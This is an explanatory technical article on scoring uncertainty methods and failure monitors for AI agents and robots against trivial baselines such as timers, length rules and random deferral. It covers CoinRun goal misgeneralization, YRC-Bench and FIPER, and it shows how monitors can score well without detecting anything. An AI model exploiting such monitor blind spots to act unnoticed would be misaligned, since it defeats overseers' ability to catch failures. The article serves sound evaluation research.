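# Timers, length thresholds and random deferral as baselines for uncertainty methods in AI safety evaluations

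## Uncertainty methods, trivial rules and how they are scored

In machine learning, an uncertainty method is any procedure that scores how likely a model is to be wrong, or how far its current situation lies outside its training conditions. Safety evaluations use these methods to test whether a system can detect a coming failure in time to act on it. A trivial rule is a decision rule with no learned part and at most one or two set numbers, such as a timer that raises an alarm after forty steps, a threshold on answer length, or a coin toss. Researchers use trivial rules as baselines and expect a serious method to beat them, but sometimes it does not. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), an agent playing the video game CoinRun could ask an expert for help. Random requests worked better than requests based on the agent's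 own action probabilities, and about as well as requests triggered by an anomaly detector.

### What the score is for

Models tend to fail without any outward sign. An image classifier shown an unfamiliar kind of object still returns one of its known classes, and a language model can sound as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right. The problem is worse for agents, which plan and act over many steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey based on 120 core papers, point out that agents often make errors early and confidently, and that some of these errors are irreversible. Opening the wrong file does little harm, but sending an email to the wrong person cannot be undone. An evaluator therefore wants to know how often a system fails and whether anything gives warning of its failures.

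The warning has three main uses. First, a system can abstain, that is, decline to answer. The classical rule, which Lin and colleagues trace to C. K. Chow's work of 1970, sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and the penalty for abstaining at some λ below one half. The best policy is to answer only when the most probable option has a probability of at least 1 − λ, so if λ is 0.2, the system answers when it is at least 80% sure. Second, a system can defer, handing the decision to a human or a stronger system. It should defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the penalty for asking. Its own uncertainty is not enough to decide this, because a question the expert would also struggle with is not worth passing on. Third, a monitor, a component that watches the system while it runs, can raise an alarm when its score crosses a threshold so that somebody stops the run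 or takes over, and the timing of the alarm matters as much as its accuracy.

These uses call for different tests, but for a long time researchers mixed them. In *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation*, Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues (2022) complained that the field had never agreed on what to expect from an uncertainty score. They proposed five separate tasks, including deferral within a budget and error detection, and compared the uncertainty methods with a simple baseline on each.

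### Five families of uncertainty method

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) define a confidence score as any function whose continuous output is meant to separate a classifier's failures from its correct predictions. Most methods that meet this broad definition belong to one of five families.

The methods that need the least computation start from the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one. Three common summaries of those numbers are the maximum probability, the margin between the top two, and the entropy, −Σ p log p, which grows as the probability spreads over more options. These summaries can disagree about which prediction is more uncertain. The predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and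 (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) have the same maximum, but the first is more uncertain by margin (0 against 0.2) and the second by entropy (1.03 against 0.69, with natural logarithms). For a language model, the usual score is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments in which it writes. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that such likelihood scores have a length bias. At 0.95 per token, an answer of 10 tokens gets 0.60 and an answer of 100 tokens gets 0.006, regardless of how sound it is. Averaging over tokens reduces the bias but does not remove it, so a confidence score may still act partly as a length rule.

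An ensemble runs one input through several models trained for the same task and measures their disagreement, in order to distinguish ignorance from ambiguity. If two models both give 50:50, they agree that the case is ambiguous. If one gives 100:0 and the other 0:100, the average is still 50:50, but the models disagree, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the members plus the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of model, and this second term measures ignorance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to robot controllers that produce a movement by shifting random noise in small steps in a learned direction. Its score is a weighted squared difference between the directions that separately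 trained controllers propose. It mostly uses two controllers because adding more slows each decision. A larger ensemble gained five points of balanced accuracy (explained below) but added 162 milliseconds per decision.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector takes the input, or the model's internal encoding of it, and measures how much it differs from the training data. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, built one from two small networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to copy the first one's outputs on observations from successful runs. The copy is less accurate on unfamiliar observations, so the copying error serves as the OOD score. This method requires no examples of failure, which is useful in robotics, where failures can cause damage. But a robot may handle an unfamiliar object perfectly well,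 so their monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only when both the OOD score and the entropy of the robot's possible next actions are too high.

Measuring agreement between sampled answers requires only the model's text. The method asks the model the same question several times and outputs, for example, the share of answers that match the most common one, so seven "Paris" and three "Lyon" give 0.7. Semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and then takes the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong to the same group when each implies the other. Either measure needs *k* samples per question, or about *k* × *T* for an agent that takes *T* steps. Grouping is also less reliable for actions. Two different database queries may return the same result, and Lin and colleagues see no general test for whether two actions are equivalent.

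A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the intermediate numbers from which the model computes its output, and estimates how likely the output is to be correct. Most probes learn from examples with known right and wrong answers. Running one at every step takes almost no compute, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial system do not have. It is also unclear how well probes generalize, since Lin and colleagues found no study that tested whether a probe trained on factual questions can predict the correctness of actions in a long task. Without access to the internals, one can ask the model how sure it is. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this self-checking as a separate group of methods, alongside those based on token probabilities, agreement and internal states.

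### Trivial rules, graded by what they read

Random deferral hands each decision to a helper with a fixed probability, regardless of the input. This probability is the method's only parameter.

A timer raises an alarm once the number of elapsed steps passes a limit. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), an audit of failure monitors for robots, calls this a clock. It gives the clock a score of *c*(*t*) = *t* + 1 at step *t*, counting from zero, and uses the same calibration and alarm procedure as for the learned monitor under audit. The timer's limit is therefore well chosen, but the timer uses no camera images, sensor readings or actions.

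Rules that use a surface property of the text or input rank above these. A length rule flags any answer over a certain number of tokens or characters, and a rule for images might flag dark pictures. Such rules use some information about the individual case, but they don't check whether the content makes sense.

Elapsed time and total length are easy to confuse. Li and colleagues stress that elapsed time is legitimate information, because an operator has it while the robot is still moving. The total length of a run is unknown until the run ends, so a baseline that uses it halfway through relies on information that is not yet available. A length rule applied to a finished answer avoids this problem because the whole answer can be measured.

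Papers often list plain softmax confidence among their simple baselines. It takes one line of code and no further training, but all of its information comes from the classifier's training. If an untrained network replaces the classifier, the maximum probability becomes noise, whereas a length rule still gives the same result on the same inputs. Jaeger and colleagues found that softmax confidence is competitive with more elaborate scores on image benchmarks, but this compares one learned signal with another and leaves open whether the benchmarks require learning at all. The same caution applies to the distance between an input and its nearest training examples, which Bouvier and colleagues use as their baseline for unfamiliar inputs, because this old and easy method still needs the training data.

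### Scoring the scores

An invented example shows how the usual metrics work. An agent attempts ten tasks, each capped at 50 steps, and fails four. The table gives each attempt's highest uncertainty score and number of steps.

| Attempt | Outcome | Highest uncertainty score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | failed | 0.90 | 50 |
| B | succeeded | 0.80 | 31 |
| C | failed | 0.70 | 50 |
| D | failed | 0.60 | 50 |
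| E | succeeded | 0.50 | 24 |
| F | succeeded | 0.40 | 50 |
| G | succeeded | 0.35 | 18 |
| H | failed | 0.30 | 22 |
| I | succeeded | 0.20 | 15 |
| J | succeeded | 0.10 | 12 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counted as half. Chance is 0.5. Four failures and six successes make 24 pairs. On the uncertainty score, failure A ranks above all six successes, C and D above five each, and H above two. That makes 18 of 24 pairs, an AUROC of 0.75. The timer's highest reading in a run is the length of the run. On the timer, the three failures that hit the cap each rank above five successes and tie with F, and H ranks above three. That makes 19.5 of 24, an AUROC of 0.81.

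Unlike AUROC, a working alarm needs a threshold. Engineers usually set it from successful attempts alone, because failures are dangerous or costly to stage. They collect a modest number of successes (for FIPER, 50 per simulated task and 10 per real one), record the highest score in each, and set the threshold at a high quantile of those maxima. The 2026 ensemble study by Römer and colleagues used the 0.9 quantile. Suppose ten further successes, separate from the table, had maxima of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65. The threshold would be the ninth value, 0.55, and one success in ten would exceed it. Engineers set the timer the same way. If nine of those ten successes finished within 40 steps, it raises its alarm after step 40.

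This procedure limits false alarms. If new successes resemble the old ones, a technique called conformal prediction, with a small correction for sample size, keeps the chance of an alarm during a successful run below a level chosen in advance. It does not guarantee that failures will be detected, because no failures are used in calibration, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy the bound. In the FIPER paper, Römer and colleagues proved the bound for a constant threshold and for a band around the average score, but their best results came from a threshold set separately at each timestep, which the proof does not cover. That version caught 91% of failures but raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs, although some of the successful runs tested took place in deliberately altered conditions, where the bound would not have held anyway.

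Balanced accuracy scores an alarm at its threshold. It is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, and chance is again 0.5. At a threshold of 0.55, the uncertainty score flags A, B, C and D. It catches three of the four failures and leaves five of the six successes alone, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.79. The result depends heavily on the threshold, since a threshold of 0.75 would give 0.54 and a threshold of 0.25 would give 0.67. The timer, set at 40 steps, flags A, C, D and F. It catches and leaves alone the same numbers as the uncertainty score does at 0.55, so its balanced accuracy is also 0.79.

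Balanced accuracy gives full credit to an alarm at the last moment, so a monitor can do well by waiting. The FIPER paper by Römer and colleagues also proposes a correction, under which a caught failure counts for less the later the alarm comes. An alarm at step 40 of 50 counts for 0.2 instead of 1. On the ten cases, this lowers the timer's score from 0.79 to 0.49. The uncertainty score would get 0.72 if it had crossed its threshold at step 10 each time, but the table doesn't show when it crossed, and published results often omit this too.

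Deferral performance is naturally plotted as a curve of overall success rate against the share of cases handed over. Suppose a human takes over the highest-scoring attempts first and always succeeds. The agent completes six of ten tasks without help. Handing over A raises the total to seven, B adds nothing, and C and D raise it to nine. The total then stays at nine until the eighth handover, which is H. Random deferral gains an average of 0.4 tasks per handover, so after four handovers it averages 7.6 completed tasks, compared with nine when the uncertainty score is used. The area under the curve is 0.86 for the uncertainty score, 0.80 for random deferral and 0.92 for a perfect ranking. The score is therefore halfway between random and perfect, just as its AUROC of 0.75 is halfway between 0.5 and 1. With a flawless helper and one decision per case, the area under the deferral curve and the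 AUROC carry the same information.

For abstention, the corresponding graph is the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the cases the system keeps against the share it keeps. Keeping all ten cases gives an error rate of 40%, and keeping the six with the lowest scores gives about 17% (one error in six). Jaeger and colleagues prefer the area under this curve to AUROC because some uncertainty methods change the model itself. A method that makes the model worse may add failures that are easy to spot, which raises its AUROC.

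In a task with many steps, the link between AUROC and the budget curve no longer holds, because help at one step affects the steps that follow. Trinh and colleagues therefore plot the agent's reward against the percentage of timesteps on which it asks for help. They move along the curve by using percentiles of the scores seen in training as thresholds; the 20th percentile of maximum probability, for example, led to requests on about 20% of steps. Evaluators also have to run random deferral to find out how well it performs in a sequential task, whereas on one-shot cases they can calculate its line without running it.

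The tie at 0.79 has several possible explanations. The benchmark may be weak, because most failures run to the cap and most successes do not, so any method that counts steps will do well and a better one has little room to improve on it. The method may be weak, missing signs of trouble that were present in the agent's behaviour. Or the step count may be a useful cue in its own right, since nine in ten successes have finished by step 40 and an attempt still running then is probably in trouble. More than one of these can be true at once, and the 0.79 figure alone cannot be used to tell them apart.

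## Random requests for help in sequential tasks

Trinh and colleagues tested random requests in CoinRun, where a player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and every other ending, such as hitting a monster or running out of time, gives nothing. A program builds each level from a number called a seed, so different seeds give different arrangements of ground, ledges and monsters.

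### An agent that runs past the coin

The failure that the agent had to notice comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a network's choices by trial and error. In the training levels, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent's skills carry over to the new levels but it pursues the wrong goal. Such an agent is a hard case for an uncertainty method because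 it still acts competently.

Trinh and colleagues trained a weak agent in the same way and a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. They ran the weak agent on 1,000 seeds of these random-coin levels. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose the action for that one step, and the weak agent took over again at the next. Requests carried no penalty in this experiment, and the researchers compared methods at equal rates of asking.

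The first five scores were based on the weak agent's action probabilities. Two were the probability and the logit (the raw network output before the softmax) of the most likely action, two were the same quantities for the action the agent sampled, and the fifth was entropy. With each score, the agent did better than it did unaided, even when it rarely asked for help, and the five scores did not differ significantly from one another. But the agent made most of its requests at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level.

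The agent may lose confidence at the wall because reaching the coin ended the level in training, so it never stood there with the game still running. Low confidence is a correct response to an unfamiliar situation, but here it arises only after the mistake. Help at that point probably does little good. The expert can move the agent one step left, but the surroundings look familiar again there, so the agent confidently runs right.

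The thresholds were set at percentiles of the training scores, and with them the agent asked for help about as often in the new levels as it would have in training. If moving the coin had made the agent less confident overall, it would have asked clearly more often. So the agent was, on average, about as confident in levels where it was failing as in levels where it had succeeded.

Since the action probabilities changed so late, Trinh and colleagues applied Deep SVDD, an OOD detector, to the observations instead. Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal observations into the smallest possible sphere and uses the distance from the centre as its anomaly score. The version that used the raw screen image barely outperformed the action-based scores, perhaps because the coin covers very few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. The version that used the latent observation,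 meaning the activations in the second-to-last layer of the weak agent's network, did better.

Both versions of Deep SVDD at best roughly matched random requests, which clearly beat the action-based scores. The latent version, which came closest to random, also spread its requests over the whole level, and the researchers found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin. Its lead over the action-based scores may therefore be due more to the timing of its requests than to anything it detected. The evidence is a set of curves from a single game, which shows that the detector had no clear advantage over random requests but not exactly how close their results were.

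### Why random help arrives in time

Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests did well because they came early, in the first and middle parts of the level. To see how much this timing can matter, suppose the agent is heading for a mistake, and help at any one of the *k* steps before it would prevent it. A rule that asks with probability *p* at each step misses all *k* steps with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so help arrives in time with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

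| Steps at which help would be in time | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.10 | *p* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

If the window is 20 steps long, asking for help at random with a 10% chance at each step prevents the mistake 88% of the time. A score that triggers the same number of requests, but only at the far wall, never prevents it. Random requests can therefore work better than a score that responds to a real feature of the task.

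A perfect score would trigger one request, inside the window, and prevent the mistake every time. At a request rate of 10%, it could improve on random requests by at most 12 percentage points, so the two might look similar on a graph. At a rate of 1%, random requests arrive in time in only 18% of cases, so a perfect score could improve on them by up to 82 points. Comparisons are therefore more informative at low request rates, which are also closer to how people would want to use an expensive expert.

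One step of help may not be enough. To reach a coin on a ledge, the agent may have to run up, jump and steer in the air, and the weak agent's next move can undo the expert's. If the agent needs help on any three of the 20 steps, random requests at a rate of 10% have a 32% chance of providing it. If it needs help on three steps in a row, the chance is below 2%. Random requests did well in CoinRun, which suggests that short corrections were often enough there. Trinh and colleagues suggest studying longer periods of help in future work, partly because frequent handovers between an agent and a human supervisor would be burdensome.

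The length of the window, *k*, also matters, and it depends on the task. If a single irreversible action does the damage with nothing leading up to it, *k* is 1 and the chance that a random request comes in time equals the request rate. A designer can therefore defeat random requests in an obvious way, by using tasks like this. The same calculation applies to a robot's failure monitor, for which a fair baseline is a random alarm with the same alarm rate.

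### Single decisions and the straight line

When each case is a single decision, there is no such window. Suppose the model's accuracy is *a*, the expert's is *b*, and a random share *r* of the cases goes to the expert. Because the cases are chosen without regard to whether the model is right, its accuracy on the remaining cases is still *a*. The combined accuracy is therefore (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*, which changes linearly from *a* to *b* as *r* goes from 0 to 1. Handing over a tenth of the cases closes a tenth of the gap between the model's accuracy and the expert's, whereas help on a tenth of the steps closed 88% of the gap in the sequential example.

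A study of glaucoma screening shows how this line works as a baseline. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) used 101,442 fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye, to test whether a classifier could defer the images it would get wrong. About 3% of the images showed glaucoma. Five methods deferred when an uncertainty score crossed a threshold, and two had learned during training when to defer. The researchers measured balanced accuracy only on the images the model kept, so an expert's accuracy does not affect the result. The random line is therefore flat, since removing images at random does not change the expected balanced accuracy of the rest.

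A method therefore does better than random deferral if its curve rises and worse if it falls. The curves for softmax confidence, a Bayesian neural network and SWAG, which samples alternative sets of network weights, rose as Wundram and Baumgartner had expected. MC Dropout runs the image through the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. Its curve started at 0.766 and fell steadily as it deferred more images. The two methods with learned deferral improved at first, but one deteriorated from around 15% deferral and the other from around 40%. One of them had mostly learned to defer images with glaucoma, regardless of whether it classified them correctly.

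An uncertainty score can correctly identify a classifier's low-confidence cases and still do worse than random deferral. Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier detects 65 of 100 glaucoma cases, most of them narrowly, and labels the other 35 healthy with high confidence. If deferring by the score sends 40 of the correct close calls to the expert, the classifier gets only 25 of the remaining 60 cases right, and its accuracy on the glaucoma cases it handles falls from 65% to 42%. The expert has spent time on cases that were already right, whereas random deferral of 40 cases would have included about 14 of the misses.

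*Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger comparison, assembled over 242,000 fundus photographs from 32 datasets and found that computationally intensive uncertainty methods did not consistently outperform simple confidence scores. This supports caution about the intensive methods, but it does not show that they are no better than a trivial rule. With one network on glaucoma, the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 0.078 for the maximum probability and 0.106 for disagreement within an ensemble. Averaging over 20 altered copies of each image lowered the area to 0.042, but it also made the classifier slightly more accurate, so not all of the gain came from the uncertainty score. On a risk-coverage graph, random deferral gives a flat line at the classifier's overall error rate.

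### YRC-Bench and the price of help

The CoinRun experiment with a moved coin covers one game and one kind of failure. The four researchers who ran it later built YRC-Bench, a benchmark named after the problem of when an agent should yield control and when it should request it back. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025), the first version of the paper, reports on 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. A novice has mastered the training tasks, an expert has mastered the test tasks, and a coordination policy decides at every step which of them acts. The test tasks have larger mazes, harder game levels, or objects in unfamiliar shapes and colours. CoinRun is one of the games, but its test levels here are harder versions of the training levels.

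This benchmark deducts points for the expert's help. The score for a step is the ordinary reward *R* if the novice acts and *R* − α*R̄* if the expert acts, where *R̄* is the expert's average reward per step on the test tasks and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the deduction. If the expert earns 8 points on average in 40 steps, *R̄* is 0.2, and at α = 0.5 each step of help lowers the score by 0.1. A run that earns 10 points with ten steps of help then scores 9. Leaving all 40 steps to the expert gives an average score of 4 at α = 0.5 and zero at α = 1. Because users will differ on how large the deduction should be, Danesh and colleagues evaluate each policy at six values of α and take the area under the resulting curve.

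Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies. The trivial rules were to always ask for help, never ask, ask with probability one half, or ask with a probability chosen in advance for each environment. The learned scores included five computed from the novice's action outputs, and Deep SVDD applied to various combinations of the screen image, the novice's hidden features and its action probabilities. No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. In several environments, random requests at a chosen rate outperformed more sophisticated methods, which the researchers found surprising.

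However, counting first places is a rough way to compare methods. If all 23 were equally good and chance decided the winner in each environment, about one method would still win three or more on average. Near-identical methods also split wins, which lowers the counts for the five action-based scores more than the count for random requests. The count shows that no learned score dominates, but it is weaker evidence that random requests are especially good.

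If asking with probability *p* gave exactly a fraction *p* of the benefit of always asking, as it does with single decisions, the score minus the penalty for help would be linear in *p*. The agent should then either never ask or always ask, depending on the penalty. An intermediate rate can beat both only where a little help gives more than its proportional share of the benefit, for example because it arrives before a mistake. So any environment where an intermediate rate truly beats both extremes has the kind of window described above.

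Danesh and colleagues also tuned the random rule in YRC-Bench. They chose its probability, and the thresholds for the learned scores, to do well in a simulation of the test. For this simulation, they trained a weakened novice, had the real novice act as the expert, and ran the pair on the training tasks. This requires no access to the real expert or the test tasks, but the researchers must know roughly how badly the novice does on the test tasks. The random rule is still trivial, but an operator who arbitrarily chose a probability of 10% might do much worse.

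The rehearsal also affected the choice of environments. Danesh and colleagues kept those where the weakened novice scored at most half as much as the real novice on the training tasks, and at most five times as much as the real novice on the test tasks. They excluded several environments that did not meet these conditions, and noted that the rehearsal had worked poorly in many of them. The strong results for random requests therefore apply to environments where one can find a reasonable rate beforehand. It is unclear whether the exclusions favoured random requests over the learned scores, since all these methods relied on the same rehearsal.

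### How much room the oracle policies show

A tie between a learned score and random requests would be uninteresting if both were close to the best possible result. Both studies checked this with oracle policies, which learn when to ask by training on the test tasks themselves, with the expert present. Nobody could use such a policy in a new situation, but its score estimates what is attainable. Human judgment of when the agent should ask may be a less reliable standard. According to Duo's *Skyline*, part of the documentation of a software package for the same problem, people can judge this poorly because situations that are hard for an AI agent may not be hard for humans, and vice versa.

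In CoinRun, Trinh and colleagues trained one oracle policy on the screen image and another on the weak agent's latent features. Both did far better than random requests and all the learned scores. They also did better than the expert playing alone, presumably because they used each agent where it was stronger. Deep SVDD and random requests therefore tied well below the best achievable performance.

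The policy that saw the screen asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that saw only the latent features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, and tended to ask near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's internal state does not represent the coin. In training, the agent earned its reward by going right, so the network did not have to track the coin as a separate object. If the coin is missing from the latent features, no score computed from them can detect that the coin is in the wrong place.

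This explanation is attractive, but the evidence for its strongest form is indirect. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it, which suggests at least a trace of sensitivity to the coin, although those were different training runs. Trinh and colleagues point out that the coin often lay on a ledge. A policy that asks for help near ledges should then ask more when the coin is present, but this one asked less, which is a little puzzling. A probe trained to find the coin in the agent's activations would test the claim more directly.

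Another reason to doubt that the missing coin explains everything is that the oracle policy on latent features had the same information as the latent version of Deep SVDD and still did far better. Ledges are common in the training levels, so an anomaly detector is unlikely to flag them, but they were good places to ask for help because the expert's choice of jump made a large difference there. Unfamiliarity is only a proxy for how much the expert would improve on the agent, and it seems to have been a poor proxy in CoinRun.

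Changing the training levels can also change what the agent learns to represent. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the levels, the agents went for the coin much more reliably. This method improves the agent rather than the rule for when it asks for help, and it requires knowing in advance which two things the agent is likely to confuse.

YRC-Bench also provides a way to find which part of a method is weak. Danesh and colleagues divide each method into a proposer, which generates candidate policies, and a validator, which picks one of them. With a threshold score, the proposer generates the same rule at 11 thresholds, and the rehearsal serves as the validator. They then replace one part at a time with an ideal version. A validator with access to the real test conditions improved performance little in most environments, except in CoinRun and the combat game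 Bossfight. A proposer that trained policies on the test tasks improved performance substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. The researchers infer that the main limitation is the narrow class of policies considered, since a single threshold on a single score cannot express a complex strategy for asking for help.

The second replacement, however, both allows richer policies and lets the ideal proposer learn from the test tasks and the expert, which are not available to the ordinary methods. Some of the improvement must come from this extra information, but the experiment does not show how much. A richer policy trained only on the training tasks might do no better than a threshold.

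The gap varies widely between tasks. In a robot task of packing pairs of objects into a box, the worst oracle policy scored 0.83 and the best ordinary method 0.73. In the other four robot tasks, Danesh and colleagues report relative gaps of at least 21% to 40%. In two of the mazes and a climbing game, some learned scores came close to the oracle policies. A tie with random requests would therefore point to an unsolved problem in the robot tasks, but in the climbing game it might only show that the task is too easy to separate the methods.

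Oracle policies with access to the raw observation did better than those restricted to the novice's features or outputs in 15 of the benchmark's 19 environments. The advantage was smaller in the mazes, where the observations are simple and the novice's features already contain most of the relevant information. This fits the CoinRun result that an agent trained only to act alone does not necessarily retain the information it would need to decide when to ask for help.

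The published version of the benchmark paper, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), keeps the rehearsal and the division into proposer and validator as tools for future work on better methods. The same four researchers produced the CoinRun study, so the paper extends their result but does not independently replicate it. Duo's *Problem setting* still lists extremely sparing use of the expert as an open challenge. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, which comes from work on deferring decisions to human experts, goes beyond a single threshold. It argues for using uncertainty to switch between deferral policies when conditions change, because policies learned under the old conditions then become unreliable. In a task with many steps, such a system would still have to outperform random requests made at the same rate.

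## Elapsed time as a failure alarm for robots

Random requests for help do well when a task has many steps at which help would still be in time. The number of steps also matters for alarms, because in many robot evaluations failed attempts last longer than successful ones. A timer can then score almost perfectly without any information about what the robot is doing.

### Why failures get more chances to set off an alarm

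A rollout is one attempt by a robot at a task. In many evaluations, the rollout stops as soon as the robot completes the task. A robot that has dropped the object or got stuck never completes it, so its rollout continues until the time limit. Under the usual definitions, given in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a failed rollout is a true positive if the monitor gives a warning at any timestep, and a successful rollout is a true negative only if the monitor never gives one.

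Suppose most successful rollouts end in under 30 steps, while failed ones run to the 50-step limit. A timer set to 40 steps goes off in every failed rollout and hardly any successful ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to unequal exposure. A rollout's exposure is how long it is observed, and so how many chances a monitor has to raise an alarm. Here exposure depends on the outcome, so the evaluators' rule for stopping rollouts affects the monitor's score.

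Monitors that do not count steps also benefit when failures last longer than successes. For example, a monitor could output a random number at every step and score each rollout by its highest number, which is a common scoring rule. If a success lasts 20 steps and a failure 50, the highest of the 70 numbers is equally likely to fall on any step, so it falls in the failed rollout 50 times out of 70. The random monitor therefore has an AUROC of 0.71.

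The effect is stronger when a monitor adds up its scores, because a sum of positive numbers grows with every step. One version of the detector in *SAFE* (2025) keeps such a running total. It scores each step between 0 and 1 from the internal features of a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Training pushes the total towards *t* at step *t* of a failed rollout and towards zero in a successful one. A perfectly trained detector would therefore be a timer that runs only in failed rollouts, but an imperfect one may also run, more slowly, in successful rollouts. The *SAFE* evaluation corrects for this by comparing rollouts of equal length.

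*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan et al., 2026) includes elapsed time in its monitor's score. The monitor uses a robot model's activations to estimate what fraction of the task remains, then subtracts the fraction that would remain at time *t* in an average successful run, 1 − *t*/*μ*, where *μ* is the average length of such a run. In a successful run, the estimate falls as time passes and the score stays near zero. If the estimate never changed, the score would rise by 1/*μ* at every step, so the monitor would be a timer.

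Taking the highest score from each of 600 simulated rollouts gave an AUROC of 0.909. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not include a timer among their baselines or state whether successful rollouts stopped early, so it is hard to tell how much the estimate contributed. With false alarms held to 5%, the monitor had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through an episode and 64% of them by the end. A timer would show the same pattern, but so would a good monitor if most failures happened late. Rerunning the evaluation with a constant in place of the estimate would show how much the estimate contributed.

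### The length-only ceiling

Li and colleagues derive the highest balanced accuracy that a rule can reach using only elapsed time, measured in steps. Let *F*<sub>S</sub>(*τ*) be the share of successful rollouts that have ended by step *τ*, and *F*<sub>F</sub>(*τ*) the same share for failed rollouts. The maximum is (1 + *D*)/2, where *D* is the largest value of *F*<sub>S</sub>(*τ*) − *F*<sub>F</sub>(*τ*) over all steps.

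A rule based only on elapsed time raises its first alarm at a fixed step *τ*, in exactly those rollouts that last longer than *τ*. It catches a share 1 − *F*<sub>F</sub>(*τ*) of the failures and raises no alarm in a share *F*<sub>S</sub>(*τ*) of the successes. The average of these two shares is ½[1 + *F*<sub>S</sub>(*τ*) − *F*<sub>F</sub>(*τ*)]. The best choice of *τ* makes *F*<sub>S</sub>(*τ*) − *F*<sub>F</sub>(*τ*) equal to *D*, so the ceiling is ½(1 + *D*). A rule that never raises an alarm scores 0.5.

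Suppose 90% of successes end by step 30, the other 10% end at step 50, and all failures reach step 50. At step 30 the difference is 0.9 − 0, so *D* is 0.9 and the ceiling is 0.95. If a fifth of the failures also ended by step 30, perhaps because the evaluator stopped the run after the robot knocked the object off the table, *D* would be 0.7 and the ceiling 0.85. If every rollout ran for 50 steps, *D* would be zero and no timer could do better than chance. In the earlier invented table of ten attempts, *D* is 0.58 and the ceiling is 0.79, which the timer set at 40 steps reached.

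An evaluator can compute the ceiling from a list of run lengths and outcomes before running any monitor. The ceiling describes the test set, and an operator could not count on reaching it, because computing it means choosing the best step after seeing the test lengths. A real timer gets its limit from earlier successful runs and may do worse. Monitors that use other information can exceed the ceiling. If a learned monitor scores below it, elapsed time alone could have produced a score at least as high, but the monitor may or may not depend on elapsed time.

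The problem may get worse as robots improve. If a new control policy finishes its successful runs sooner but its failures last as long as before, *F*<sub>S</sub> rises at every step and *F*<sub>F</sub> does not change, so the ceiling rises or stays the same.

### FIPER on five tasks

Li and colleagues ran the official code for FIPER, a monitor by Römer and colleagues that combines an OOD score with the entropy of the robot's possible next actions. Using the published rollouts for five tasks, they came within 0.05 of the published results on each task. They then ran the timer through the same pipeline, including the choice of threshold type. The table gives balanced accuracy.

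| Task | Successes / failures tested | Length-only ceiling | Timer | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 255 / 145 | 0.76 | 0.726 | 0.661 |
| Stacking | 315 / 485 | 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.732 |
| PushT | 102 / 198 | 1.00 | 0.971 | 0.712 |
| Pretzel | 10 / 10 | 0.90 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| PushChair | 10 / 10 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.969 |

The timer matched or exceeded FIPER on four of the five tasks. Pretzel and PushChair are weak evidence because each has only 20 test rollouts; on Pretzel, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.15 to 0.15. The timer's lead is clear on Sorting (0.064, with an interval from 0.024 to 0.105) and large on PushT, where the robot must push a T-shaped block into place. Every failed PushT rollout ran to the 38-step limit, while only about 1% of successful ones did.

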